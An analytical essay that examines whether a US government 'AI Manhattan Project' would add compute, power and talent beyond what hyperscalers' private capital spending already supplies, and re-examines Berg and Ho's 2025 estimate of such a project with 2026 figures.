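# Would state mobilization add AI resources beyond what private capital already supplies?

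## What does it mean for a government to add AI resources?

State mobilization for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's large-scale use of its money or legal powers to speed up AI development. It ranges from subsidies to taking control of companies. Its proponents often cite the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and some forecasts predict that advanced AI would arrive sooner if a government organized something similar. The analogy is weak in one respect, because no American company was building an atomic bomb in 1942, whereas private companies are already building AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, estimates the biggest US technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at roughly $670 billion, about 2% of US gross domestic product. A government speeds up development only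 if it adds something these companies would not have supplied anyway.

### The resources, and how a state can supply them

AI development draws mainly on compute, skilled people, and electricity with sites.

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Skilled people are the researchers and engineers who design, train and run AI models.

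Electricity and sites should be counted together because a data center cannot use power from a station in the wrong place. A site needs land, a building and an electrical connection that can carry its load. The largest sites now need almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds essentially no spare capacity in the US power sector for new data centers. It treats how quickly a site can get electricity as the critical factor in investment decisions.

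Each of these resources is of little use without the others. Chips in a warehouse can't train models until the substation that will power them is built. If chip factories have sold out their production, a government that doubles the electricity available to data centers adds no AI capacity for the moment. So a public program's contribution depends on which resource is short when the program delivers.

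A state can act on AI resources in two broad ways. It can buy more of them, or it can coordinate, which means changing who gets them and how soon.

The US government already uses most of the financial tools in industries related to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists an $8.9 billion equity investment in the chipmaker Intel, $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum computing companies, and loans to producers of lithium and rare earths. It also describes partnerships that include offtake agreements, or purchase guarantees, in which a buyer commits to a factory's output in advance, sometimes before the factory exists. The owner can borrow against the commitment. Direct spending is also a financial tool, whether the government buys its own chips or pays a cloud company for computing time.

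Governments can coordinate resources through priority orders, permits, and mergers or takeovers. The Defense Production Act lets the US president put government orders first and direct the allocation of scarce goods for national defense. Federal agencies invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic (Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). Permits determine when a company may build a power line or a gas plant. A government can also take partial control of a company. For example, the federal government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that gives its holder governance rights such as a veto over major decisions.

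A government can also gain control of AI companies without adding any AI resources. A Senate bill that the Congressional Research Service describes would make certain AI companies transfer a 50% equity stake to a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. The bill's purpose is to share the wealth that AI creates, and the transfer itself would not add any chips to the world's supply.

### When is a resource additional?

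The private baseline is the AI resources that would exist over time without the mobilization, including growth that companies have already planned. Additionality is the part of a publicly supported resource that would not have existed without the public action.

Suppose a cloud company plans to open a $5 billion data center in 2028 and already has the land, the financing and the chips on order. The government gives it $1 billion, and the center opens in 2028 with the same chips. A minister can truthfully announce $5 billion of publicly supported AI infrastructure, but the subsidy has zero additionality and only transfers public money to the company's shareholders.

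The answer would be different if the company spent the grant on a second hall that it would not otherwise have built, because that hall would be additional. If the grant let the center open in 2027, a year earlier than it otherwise would have, the public would gain only that extra year of the center's work.

Crowding out occurs when public spending displaces private activity, usually by raising the price of something scarce. Suppose the government builds a data center while a company is building one next door, and both bid for the same transformers and electricians. The company's center then opens late or smaller, and that loss should be subtracted from the public gain. Displacement reduces the gain to AI only if the displaced activity was itself AI. If the electricians would otherwise have wired a hospital, the hospital suffers but AI still gains. The Congressional Research Service warns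 of this wider effect, noting that concentrated AI investment, public or private, could divert capital from other sectors.

Crowding in is the opposite effect, in which public spending leads private actors to spend more than they otherwise would. A government that signs a ten-year lease on part of the cloud company's center might persuade a bank to finance one twice the size. Evidence of crowding in is easy to misread. Among Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, 71% received the government money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. State backing may have served as a signal to private investors, but the order fits equally well with state funds choosing firms that private investors were about to back anyway.

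Every claim that a government program adds AI resources rests on an estimate of the baseline, which is what companies would have had running without the program by the time it delivers. Nobody can observe this baseline directly once the government has acted. Today's capacity is the wrong baseline because the industry multiplies its capacity every year.

### The claim under test

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of mobilization in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) project by 2027 or 2028. AGI is roughly a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

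In Aschenbrenner's account, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, and the American economy goes onto a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of AI chips. Aschenbrenner thought this could happen without literal nationalization, through something closer to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, laboratories and the state.

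Much of that list is coordination. Merging the laboratories would pool compute that several owners already hold, and moving a few hundred researchers to a secure site would not add any researchers. Only the trillions and the wartime production could raise the total, but Aschenbrenner expected private spending to be vast as well. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that big technology companies would each invest "many hundreds of billions" in further expansion. Public trillions would speed things up only to the extent that they bought more than those companies were going to buy, and the chapter does not try to separate the additional purchases from those the companies would have made anyway.

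Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a government project are security, chiefly the risk that China steals the finished systems, and the need for a chain of command that does not end with a company's chief executive. He thinks security alone makes the project necessary. Extra resources are less central to his case, so a reader could accept it and still expect the project to add almost no chips.

So far, the government has created nothing close to the merged laboratory with trillions to spend that Aschenbrenner forecast. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a four-member team to coordinate Washington's AI efforts. The leading laboratories remain separate companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not failed yet.

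The other prominent statement of the idea came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), released in November with the votes of all 12 members, makes its top recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In particular, the report says Congress should give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also says the secretary of defense should give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority that an order can carry under the Defense Production Act's rules.

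The commission, then, assumed that the state would bring long-term money and priority access. It did not say how much money, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that it gave no specific funding plan. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that a year later the commission urged Congress to start a national initiative to keep ahead of China in quantum technology and AI.

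No one can say how much the contracts would add without knowing the sum to be spent. The DX rating's effect is easier to reason about, because the rating moves a buyer up the line but does not itself increase production. Where AI companies compete with other industries, as they do for electrical transformers, the rating would shift supply from those industries to AI. For an advanced AI chip, the next customer in line is usually another AI company, so the rating would mostly move chips between AI projects.

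Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that a US national project could put compute about two years ahead of its trend. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same year, governments instead gather compute that companies already own.

### Turning extra compute into time

"Two years ahead of trend" is a conversion from an amount of compute into a length of time. Suppose compute grows by the same factor every year, and a government multiplies it at one stroke. The time gained is the wait that ordinary growth would have needed to reach the same level. If the yearly growth factor is g and the multiplier is m, that wait is the number of years T for which g^T = m. Taking logarithms gives

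time gained (in years) = ln(multiplier) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If compute triples each year, doubling the amount available at a given time puts it about 7.6 months ahead of trend (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years). If compute quadruples each year, doubling puts it exactly half a year ahead.

| Compute multiplied by | Months gained at 3× yearly growth | Months gained at 4× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
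| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 19.9 |

Each extra month saved takes more resources than the last, because every doubling of resources saves the same amount of time. A given multiplier also saves less time when private resources are growing fast, because companies would soon have reached the same level on their own.

The right growth factor depends on whose compute the government multiplies. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts annual growth at 2.5-fold for the computing power of newly sold chips and fivefold for the compute used in the largest language model training runs. A doubling equals about nine months of growth at the slower of those two rates and about five months at the faster.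 Threefold annual growth is a reasonable working value for the world as a whole, and fourfold for a leading developer.

Delay quickly shrinks the gain. Suppose a government orders as much compute as the entire world has today, and it arrives in two years, about the time it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data center. If the world's compute triples each year, it will by then be nine times today's level. The government's order would add one ninth to that, equivalent to a little over a month of growth.

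The formula measures time along a compute trend, not time to a given AI capability. Epoch AI tracks capability on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The new method more than doubled the pace, without a matching change in the growth of training compute. Seven months gained on compute could therefore bring a capability forward by less than seven months if researchers also need time for ideas and experiments, or by more if the extra chips help them find better methods.

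It also matters whether the government causes a single jump or a lasting change in the growth rate. After a one-time doubling, with threefold yearly growth before and after, the project stays 7.6 months ahead. Raising yearly growth from threefold to fourfold gives a lead of only three months after one year, but six after two and more than nine after three. Pooling can produce only the jump, since a government can merge the same laboratories only once. Sustaining faster growth requires chip factories, power plants and data centers to expand more quickly year after year. If a program only brings forward sites that companies had already planned, its lead shrinks to zero as the original opening dates arrive.

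## How much does private capital already supply?

Most private investment in AI appears in company accounts as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. In October 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimated the 2026 capex of nine cloud companies at more than $957 billion, 106% above 2025, and forecast more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (Telecompaper: *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Five are American (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu).

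Four of the American companies account for about three quarters of that total. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) found from their results that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Since January, three of them have raised their full-year spending plans, and Microsoft now expects to spend more than Fitzgerald estimated then.

| Company | 2026 capex, as expected in January 2026 | 2026 capex, as expected in October 2026 |
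|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects a significant increase. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending figure by $5 billion in October because, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), outside firms delivered some of its computing capacity late. Microsoft already had the money, so more money alone would probably not have solved the problem.

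### What the totals count

These figures cover whole companies, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, and much of the rest went to things like warehouses and delivery. Cloud data centers also run websites, databases and email.

The totals also leave out some AI investment. TrendForce's nine companies do not include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, or Tesla, which buys AI servers for itself. Leasing can also keep data center spending out of a company's capex. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. It will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029, so its partners will bear most of the construction cost. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Microsoft made an accounting change in July that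 moves more of its future data center leases out of capex.

Other estimates count different kinds of spending. In July, the data firm FactSet estimated hyperscalers' 2026 spending at close to $800 billion, including finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The market researcher Dell'Oro expects more than $1 trillion of data center capex worldwide, IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reported, but that includes general-purpose computing. Adding OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute spending to any of these totals would count many of the same machines twice, because both mostly rent from cloud companies whose capex already includes them.

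Server sales give a rough figure for AI investment alone. TrendForce values the AI servers sold in 2026 at about $479 billion, three quarters of the value of all servers, as reported in 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026). Buyers also need buildings, cooling and power equipment for these servers. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure money on servers and networking and 35% on data centers. If every buyer of AI servers split its spending that way, the world's AI investment in 2026 would be about $740 billion. Epoch AI gave a higher estimate in May, when it expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. Private AI investment in 2026 is therefore probably between $700 billion and $1 trillion.

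### How the spending compares with past national projects

A trillion dollars is about 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP). At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP and the Apollo program about 0.8%. By Epoch AI's figure, companies are spending nearly four times Apollo's peak share of GDP and more than seven times the Manhattan Project's.

The comparison slightly overstates AI spending relative to the older projects, because it divides a worldwide sum by one country's output. Chinese companies spend part of the money, and American companies spend part of theirs abroad. Microsoft, for example, opened 31 data centers across five continents in a single quarter. Even inside the United States, much of the money spent on a data center goes to chips and memory made in Asia. But correcting for this would not close the gap. The four American companies' plans for 2026 equal about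 2.2% of US GDP, and if only half of that stayed in the country, it would still exceed Apollo's share.

At its peak, Apollo took a share of the US economy that would be worth about $265 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project's peak share would be worth about $130 billion. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. A government AI program on Apollo's scale would add roughly as much spending as one more very large hyperscaler, in an industry that already has several.

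Direct federal spending on AI is far smaller. Civilian research programs cost a few billion dollars a year, and the total reaches tens of billions only if one counts drones and other autonomous weapons. The government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel, one of its largest recent investments in the chip industry, equals a little over three days of the nine cloud companies' capital spending.

### How much of the growth is only higher prices?

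A government adds AI resources by adding chips, so private supply has to be measured in chips too. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running by then, because installation takes one or two quarters. The cumulative total sold tripled during 2025, so customers bought about 13 million of the 20 million that year.

Spending twice as much money in 2026 may not buy twice as many chips, because part of the extra money only pays higher prices. Directions on Microsoft reported that in April Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in calendar 2026 and attributed $25 billion of that, or 13%, to higher component prices. If the nine cloud companies all faced the same 13%, price increases would cost them about $125 billion this year, nearly the cost of a modern Manhattan Project.

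Memory chips are the main cause. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), contract prices for the working memory in servers rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise by roughly another 270% in 2026. TrendForce estimates that memory of all kinds makes up 47% of cloud companies' capex this year. Even if memory prices had only doubled on average, the increase would account for nearly a quarter of capex, well above Microsoft's 13%. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Microsoft gave its figure in April, and large buyers may also hold older contracts at lower prices.

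TrendForce also predicts that memory will take 68% of capex in 2027, which is hard to believe. For every $100 that cloud companies spend in 2026, $53 goes on things other than memory. TrendForce's August forecast implies that they will spend $150 in 2027 for each of those $100, and a 68% share for memory would leave only $48 for everything else. They would have to spend less on processors, buildings and power equipment than they do now, while receiving about a third more AI servers. Memory is clearly absorbing a large part of the new money, but probably less than TrendForce predicts.

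Servers without AI chips give a cleaner measure because their design changes slowly. The research firm IDC found that their average price had risen 33.5% in a year, from about $9,800 to nearly $13,000, while unit sales rose 16.7%. So about two thirds of the growth in that market came from price. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), who reported the figures for IDC, add that buyers are securing parts further ahead in case prices rise again. Some of this year's spending therefore pays for next year's supply. For all servers, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* forecasts 54% more revenue in 2026 from only about 12% more machines.

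The same problem affects the forecast for 2027. In October, TrendForce raised its expected growth in capex from 50% to 60%, mainly because complete servers will cost more, shortages are pushing up quotes for parts, and some suppliers now want customers to pay in advance. Higher prices add no servers, and prepayment only moves cash earlier. The extra ten percentage points come to nearly $100 billion, most of which is not new capacity.

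Counting servers instead of dollars makes the opposite error and understates the growth in compute. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise by nearly 36% in 2027 and their value by more than 90%, which implies that the average server will cost about 40% more. Part of that increase is inflation in memory prices, but 2027 servers will also have newer, faster chips that provide more compute, so neither figure accurately measures the growth in compute.

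Compute purchases in 2026 can still be estimated roughly. If price increases absorb 13% to 24% of the nine companies' capex, their real spending would rise by about 60% to 80%, instead of 106%. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more compute per dollar each year. The gain in 2025 was nearer 60%, judging by new installations, which grew 2.7-fold while hyperscaler capex rose about 70%. If the 2026 gain is between 30% and 60%, customers would buy 27 million to 38 million H100-equivalents that year. Cumulative sales would reach roughly 47 million to 58 million by the end of the year, or 2.4 to 2.9 times the level a year earlier.

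That is a little short of another tripling, but even the low end means more than 2 million H100-equivalents a month, which exceeds the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. Customers evidently want even more. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which suggests that chip supply was limiting growth at least as much as money was.

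### Why any fixed baseline goes out of date

Hyperscalers spent $97 billion on capex in 2020, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and are expected to spend about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. A plan based on the 2024 figure would leave out more than two thirds of the private spending expected in 2026.

Professional forecasters have not done much better. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by cloud service providers (CSPs) three times between October 2025 and May 2026. It published *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) in October, *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) three weeks later, and *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) in February. By May, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026)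 put the figure at $830 billion. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reported the August update.

| Date of TrendForce's forecast | Forecast capex for 2026 | Implied growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | over $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | over $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | over $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | about $830 billion | 79% |
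| August 2026 | about $887 billion | 91% |
| October 2026 | over $957 billion | 106% |

TrendForce added ByteDance to its list in May, which accounts for perhaps $40 billion of the rise. That change does not affect the growth rates, which more than quadrupled in twelve months. Higher memory prices also explain some of the revision. But a government that designed a program in October 2025 around TrendForce's forecast would have expected companies to spend about $440 billion less in 2026 than they are now on course to spend.

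An Apollo-sized public budget of $265 billion would have equaled 57% of the nine companies' capex in 2025. It would equal 28% of their capex in 2026 and, if TrendForce's forecast is right, about 17% in 2027.

Forecasts for 2027 differ widely. Vanguard reports an analysts' consensus of about $1.1 trillion. In late November, DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026) gave an expected $1.17 trillion for cloud companies. TrendForce forecast about $1.3 trillion in August and more than $1.5 trillion in October. These estimates cover different groups of companies, which explains some of the spread. The gap between the lowest and highest is about $400 billion, one and a half times the Apollo-sized budget of $265 billion. If a government spent that budget in 2027 and total investment came to $1.4 trillion, nobody could tell from the total alone whether the public money had added anything.

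Signed contracts are firmer evidence than forecasts. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not yet begun. The purchase commitments run over several years and cover energy and inventory as well as computing equipment, but they belong in the baseline because Alphabet made them without state mobilization.

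The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart has spending staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, and some investors doubt that companies can sustain even that. Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of compute would still grow on a flat budget, because new chips add to the old ones and each generation provides more compute per dollar. But growth would slow. If compute per dollar kept rising by 30% a year, the stock would roughly double in 2027 and grow by only about half in 2029.

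At that slower pace, doubling the stock would save more than 20 months instead of 7.6, but it would also take far more chips because the stock would be much larger by then.

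## What did the main estimate of a US national project find, and does it still hold?

Berg and Ho published the main estimate of what a US national AI project could achieve, for Epoch AI in July 2025. They estimated that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model using about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. This training run, the long computation that produces a model, would be about 500 times as large as the one for xAI's Grok 3, the largest then known, and almost 10,000 times as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. Berg and Ho judged that a run of this size would be about two years ahead of trend.

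People mean different things by a "Manhattan Project for AI". Berg and Ho defined it as a project that the US government starts, that consolidates private AI resources, including compute, and in which total investment in compute reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed money and political support and asked what physical limits would allow, without recommending or predicting such a project. Because their definition includes both buying compute and pooling it, we can't tell from the two-year result alone which of these saves the time.

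### Two ways to count the chips

In one calculation, Berg and Ho assume the project spends Apollo's peak share of GDP, about $244 billion a year in 2025, for three years, with 80% going to hardware. In the first year, a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, which implies a price of about $45,000 for an H100 chip. Each year after that, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much as the year before. The chips then work on one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

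Two adjustments remain. Training runs get only about 40% of the arithmetic that a chip could do in theory, so Berg and Ho multiply by 0.4. They also multiply by two, because a chip works about twice as fast on numbers stored in 8 bits as on the 16-bit numbers behind the price figure. The whole calculation is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

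These inputs still hold up fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit training as common at the major laboratories. If compute per dollar kept improving at its 2025 pace of about 60% a year, rather than the 30% Berg and Ho assumed, the same budget would pay for a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.

The other calculation starts from what companies were already buying rather than from the budget. Berg and Ho took Nvidia's data center revenue, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute, and depreciated the chips over four years. That gave $99 billion of AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025. Extending the sales trend added about $230 billion a year, for a total of around 27 million H100-equivalents. They wrote that these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations if used together for 100 days.

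The figure of 3 × 10²⁹ operations looks too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They would have to run at 65% to reach 3 × 10²⁹. The discrepancy matters little, because 1.8 × 10²⁹ is close to the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, and compute that grows fourfold a year would rise from 1.8 × 10²⁹ to 3 × 10²⁹ in about four months.

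### Where the two years come from

The Apollo-sized budget would buy about 17 million H100-equivalents, while the sales trend leads to 27 million without government money. Berg and Ho point out that the budget is in line with the trend in Nvidia's sales to US companies, which mostly settles whether the project would add resources. If companies were going to spend $230 billion a year, a government that spent $244 billion in their place would end up with nearly the same number of chips.

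If the public money instead came on top of the private money, and chipmakers could fill both sets of orders, the country would have 44 million H100-equivalents rather than 27 million. With compute tripling each year, that is a lead of about five months. Berg and Ho do not make this claim, and they say they left out the effect of extra demand on prices.

They credit consolidation with much more. In a note, they estimate that putting the country's compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, which they value at about a year. At fourfold yearly growth, the formula for converting compute into time gives a similar figure of 12 to 14 months.

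That leaves about another year to explain. Two years of fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 16, and consolidation accounts for a factor of four or five. Most of the remaining three- to fourfold gain must come from how the project uses its chips. When Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation adds a year, they assume that the largest training run takes the same share of the project's compute as before, but their headline run uses all of it for 100 days.

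No leading company devotes all its chips to a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, that fleet could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. The largest training run whose size Epoch AI reports, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about one twenty-fourth as many. There may have been larger runs, since laboratories now publish less about them. But OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs.

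A government could order every chip onto one model, but it would have to switch off ChatGPT and its competitors for more than three months, along with the experiments researchers use to learn how to train the next model. If it left half the chips doing their usual work, the largest possible training run would be half the size, which would remove six months of the lead at fourfold annual growth. This part of the gain comes from reallocating chips away from existing services and research.

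The project's two-year lead also depends on the assumed growth rate. At fourfold annual growth, training runs would take about four and a half years to grow 500-fold from Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, and would reach that size in the second half of 2029. Epoch AI puts growth for the largest training runs at fivefold a year, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, ordinary growth would reach the same size around the end of 2028, and the project would be only about one year ahead.

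### The estimate with 2026 figures

Berg and Ho's budget comes to $732 billion over three years. Companies will probably invest about that much or more in AI in 2026 alone.

Their investment is worldwide and goes partly on buildings and power equipment, so hardware spending is a better comparison. Berg and Ho's project would spend about $195 billion a year on hardware, compared with TrendForce's figure of $479 billion for AI servers worldwide in 2026. Epoch AI's customs-based estimates indicate that 78% of new compute in the first half of the year went to the United States (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). If the US share of spending is the same, American buyers are spending about $370 billion on AI servers this year, nearly twice the project's yearly hardware budget.

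The chips have also arrived early. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, customers will buy about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the middle of the range that capex implies, and cumulative sales will pass 50 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the compute sold since 2022 at 72%. At that share, about 38 million H100-equivalents would be in the United States.

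Not all of these will be running yet. On the same growth path, the United States had received about 23 million by the end of June and 30 million by the end of September. With the usual installation lag, the number running by the end of 2026 should be between those figures. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate applies to the total stock, it also implies about 30 million for September, but the two estimates are not independent because both rely on Epoch AI's chip sales data.

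*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies an even higher world total. It reports that more than 60 large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, and equates this with 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies 44 million worldwide, including 32 million in the United States. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much compute was running that month.

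The two counts also include different chips. Berg and Ho used only Nvidia's revenue and left out Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which they estimated made up about 25% of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Epoch AI's newer totals include TPUs, as well as chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. TPUs are now a large omission, since shipments by Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If TPUs still make up a quarter of the total, the US figure of 38 million falls to about 28 million without them. Berg and Ho also wrote off old chips, while Epoch AI's totals still count them. Adjusting for this makes little difference, because most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old.

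So by a fair comparison, at the end of 2026 the United States will have roughly the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho estimated for a year later, and without a national project. If the government took over every AI chip now running in the country, it could probably perform between 1.6 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. If the US stock only doubles in 2027, the 100-day figure at the end of that year will be about 5 × 10²⁹.

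Berg and Ho were therefore right about how large a training run the country's chips could support, and if anything too cautious. But private buyers supplied the growth, which leaves less for public money to add. At the average cost of new AI capacity in 2026, an Apollo-sized budget of $265 billion a year would buy 9 million to 12 million H100-equivalents. Even if none of these displaced private purchases, they would put the US stock only two to three months ahead of where threefold growth would take it.

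### How much power would the project need?

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They concluded that a determined government could supply that much power without much difficulty, and that chips would remain the tighter limit for some time.

Berg and Ho start with a server of eight H100s, which needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Cooling and other losses add 10%, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. They then allow for newer chips, with work per watt rising 40% a year, which lowers the requirement to about 18.5 gigawatts. Finally, they multiply by a "utilization" of 0.4 to get 7.4 gigawatts.

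The last step appears to be a mistake. The 0.4 in the training calculation is the useful arithmetic that chips do as a share of their theoretical maximum. A chip that reaches 40% of its theoretical speed often spends the rest of its time moving data or waiting for another chip, and it still draws much of its full power. Servers do use less than their rated power on average, but a factor of 0.4 is far too low. If they used 80%, the project would need about 15 gigawatts. A site's electrical connection also has to carry peak demand, which is higher than the average.

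OpenAI's data centers provide a check on Berg and Ho's power figure. The company reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which works out to 1.09 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Berg and Ho's figure works out to 0.27 kilowatts. At that rate, the same fleet would have needed less than half a gigawatt.

OpenAI's chips were older than the ones a project would have by the end of 2027, so the table adjusts for efficiency using Berg and Ho's rate of 40% a year. It also adds their 10% for cooling to OpenAI's power figure, because Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI reported only the power of its computing equipment.

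| Basis of the estimate | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Gigawatts for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 0.27 | 7.4 |
| Berg and Ho, without the 0.4 | 0.69 | 18.5 |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.20 | 32 |
| The same, after one year of efficiency gains | 0.86 | 23 |
| The same, after two years of efficiency gains | 0.61 | 16.5 |

A reasonable corrected range for the end of 2027 is 15 to 20 gigawatts, at least twice the published figure. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's fleet would widen that range to 13 to 23 gigawatts. The chips already in the country are less efficient, so 27 million of them probably need more than 20 gigawatts today.

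Other evidence also suggests a figure well above 7.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI lists a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 1.6 kilowatts each, although its chips are less efficient than Nvidia's recent ones. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, in The Decoder, reported that the hardware making up the world's total, then 15 million H100-equivalents, needed more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's sales database counts only the chips' rated power, and a whole data center typically draws about twice as much.

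The correction matters most if the project puts all its chips in one place, which Berg and Ho assumed because it was the hardest case for power. They pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which would power the whole project by their figure but meet only about half of the corrected requirement of 18.5 gigawatts. They also considered enlarging sites already under way, which they estimated would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity at Abilene or 6% of Pennsylvania's at Homer City. With the corrected requirement, those shares become about 10% and 29%.

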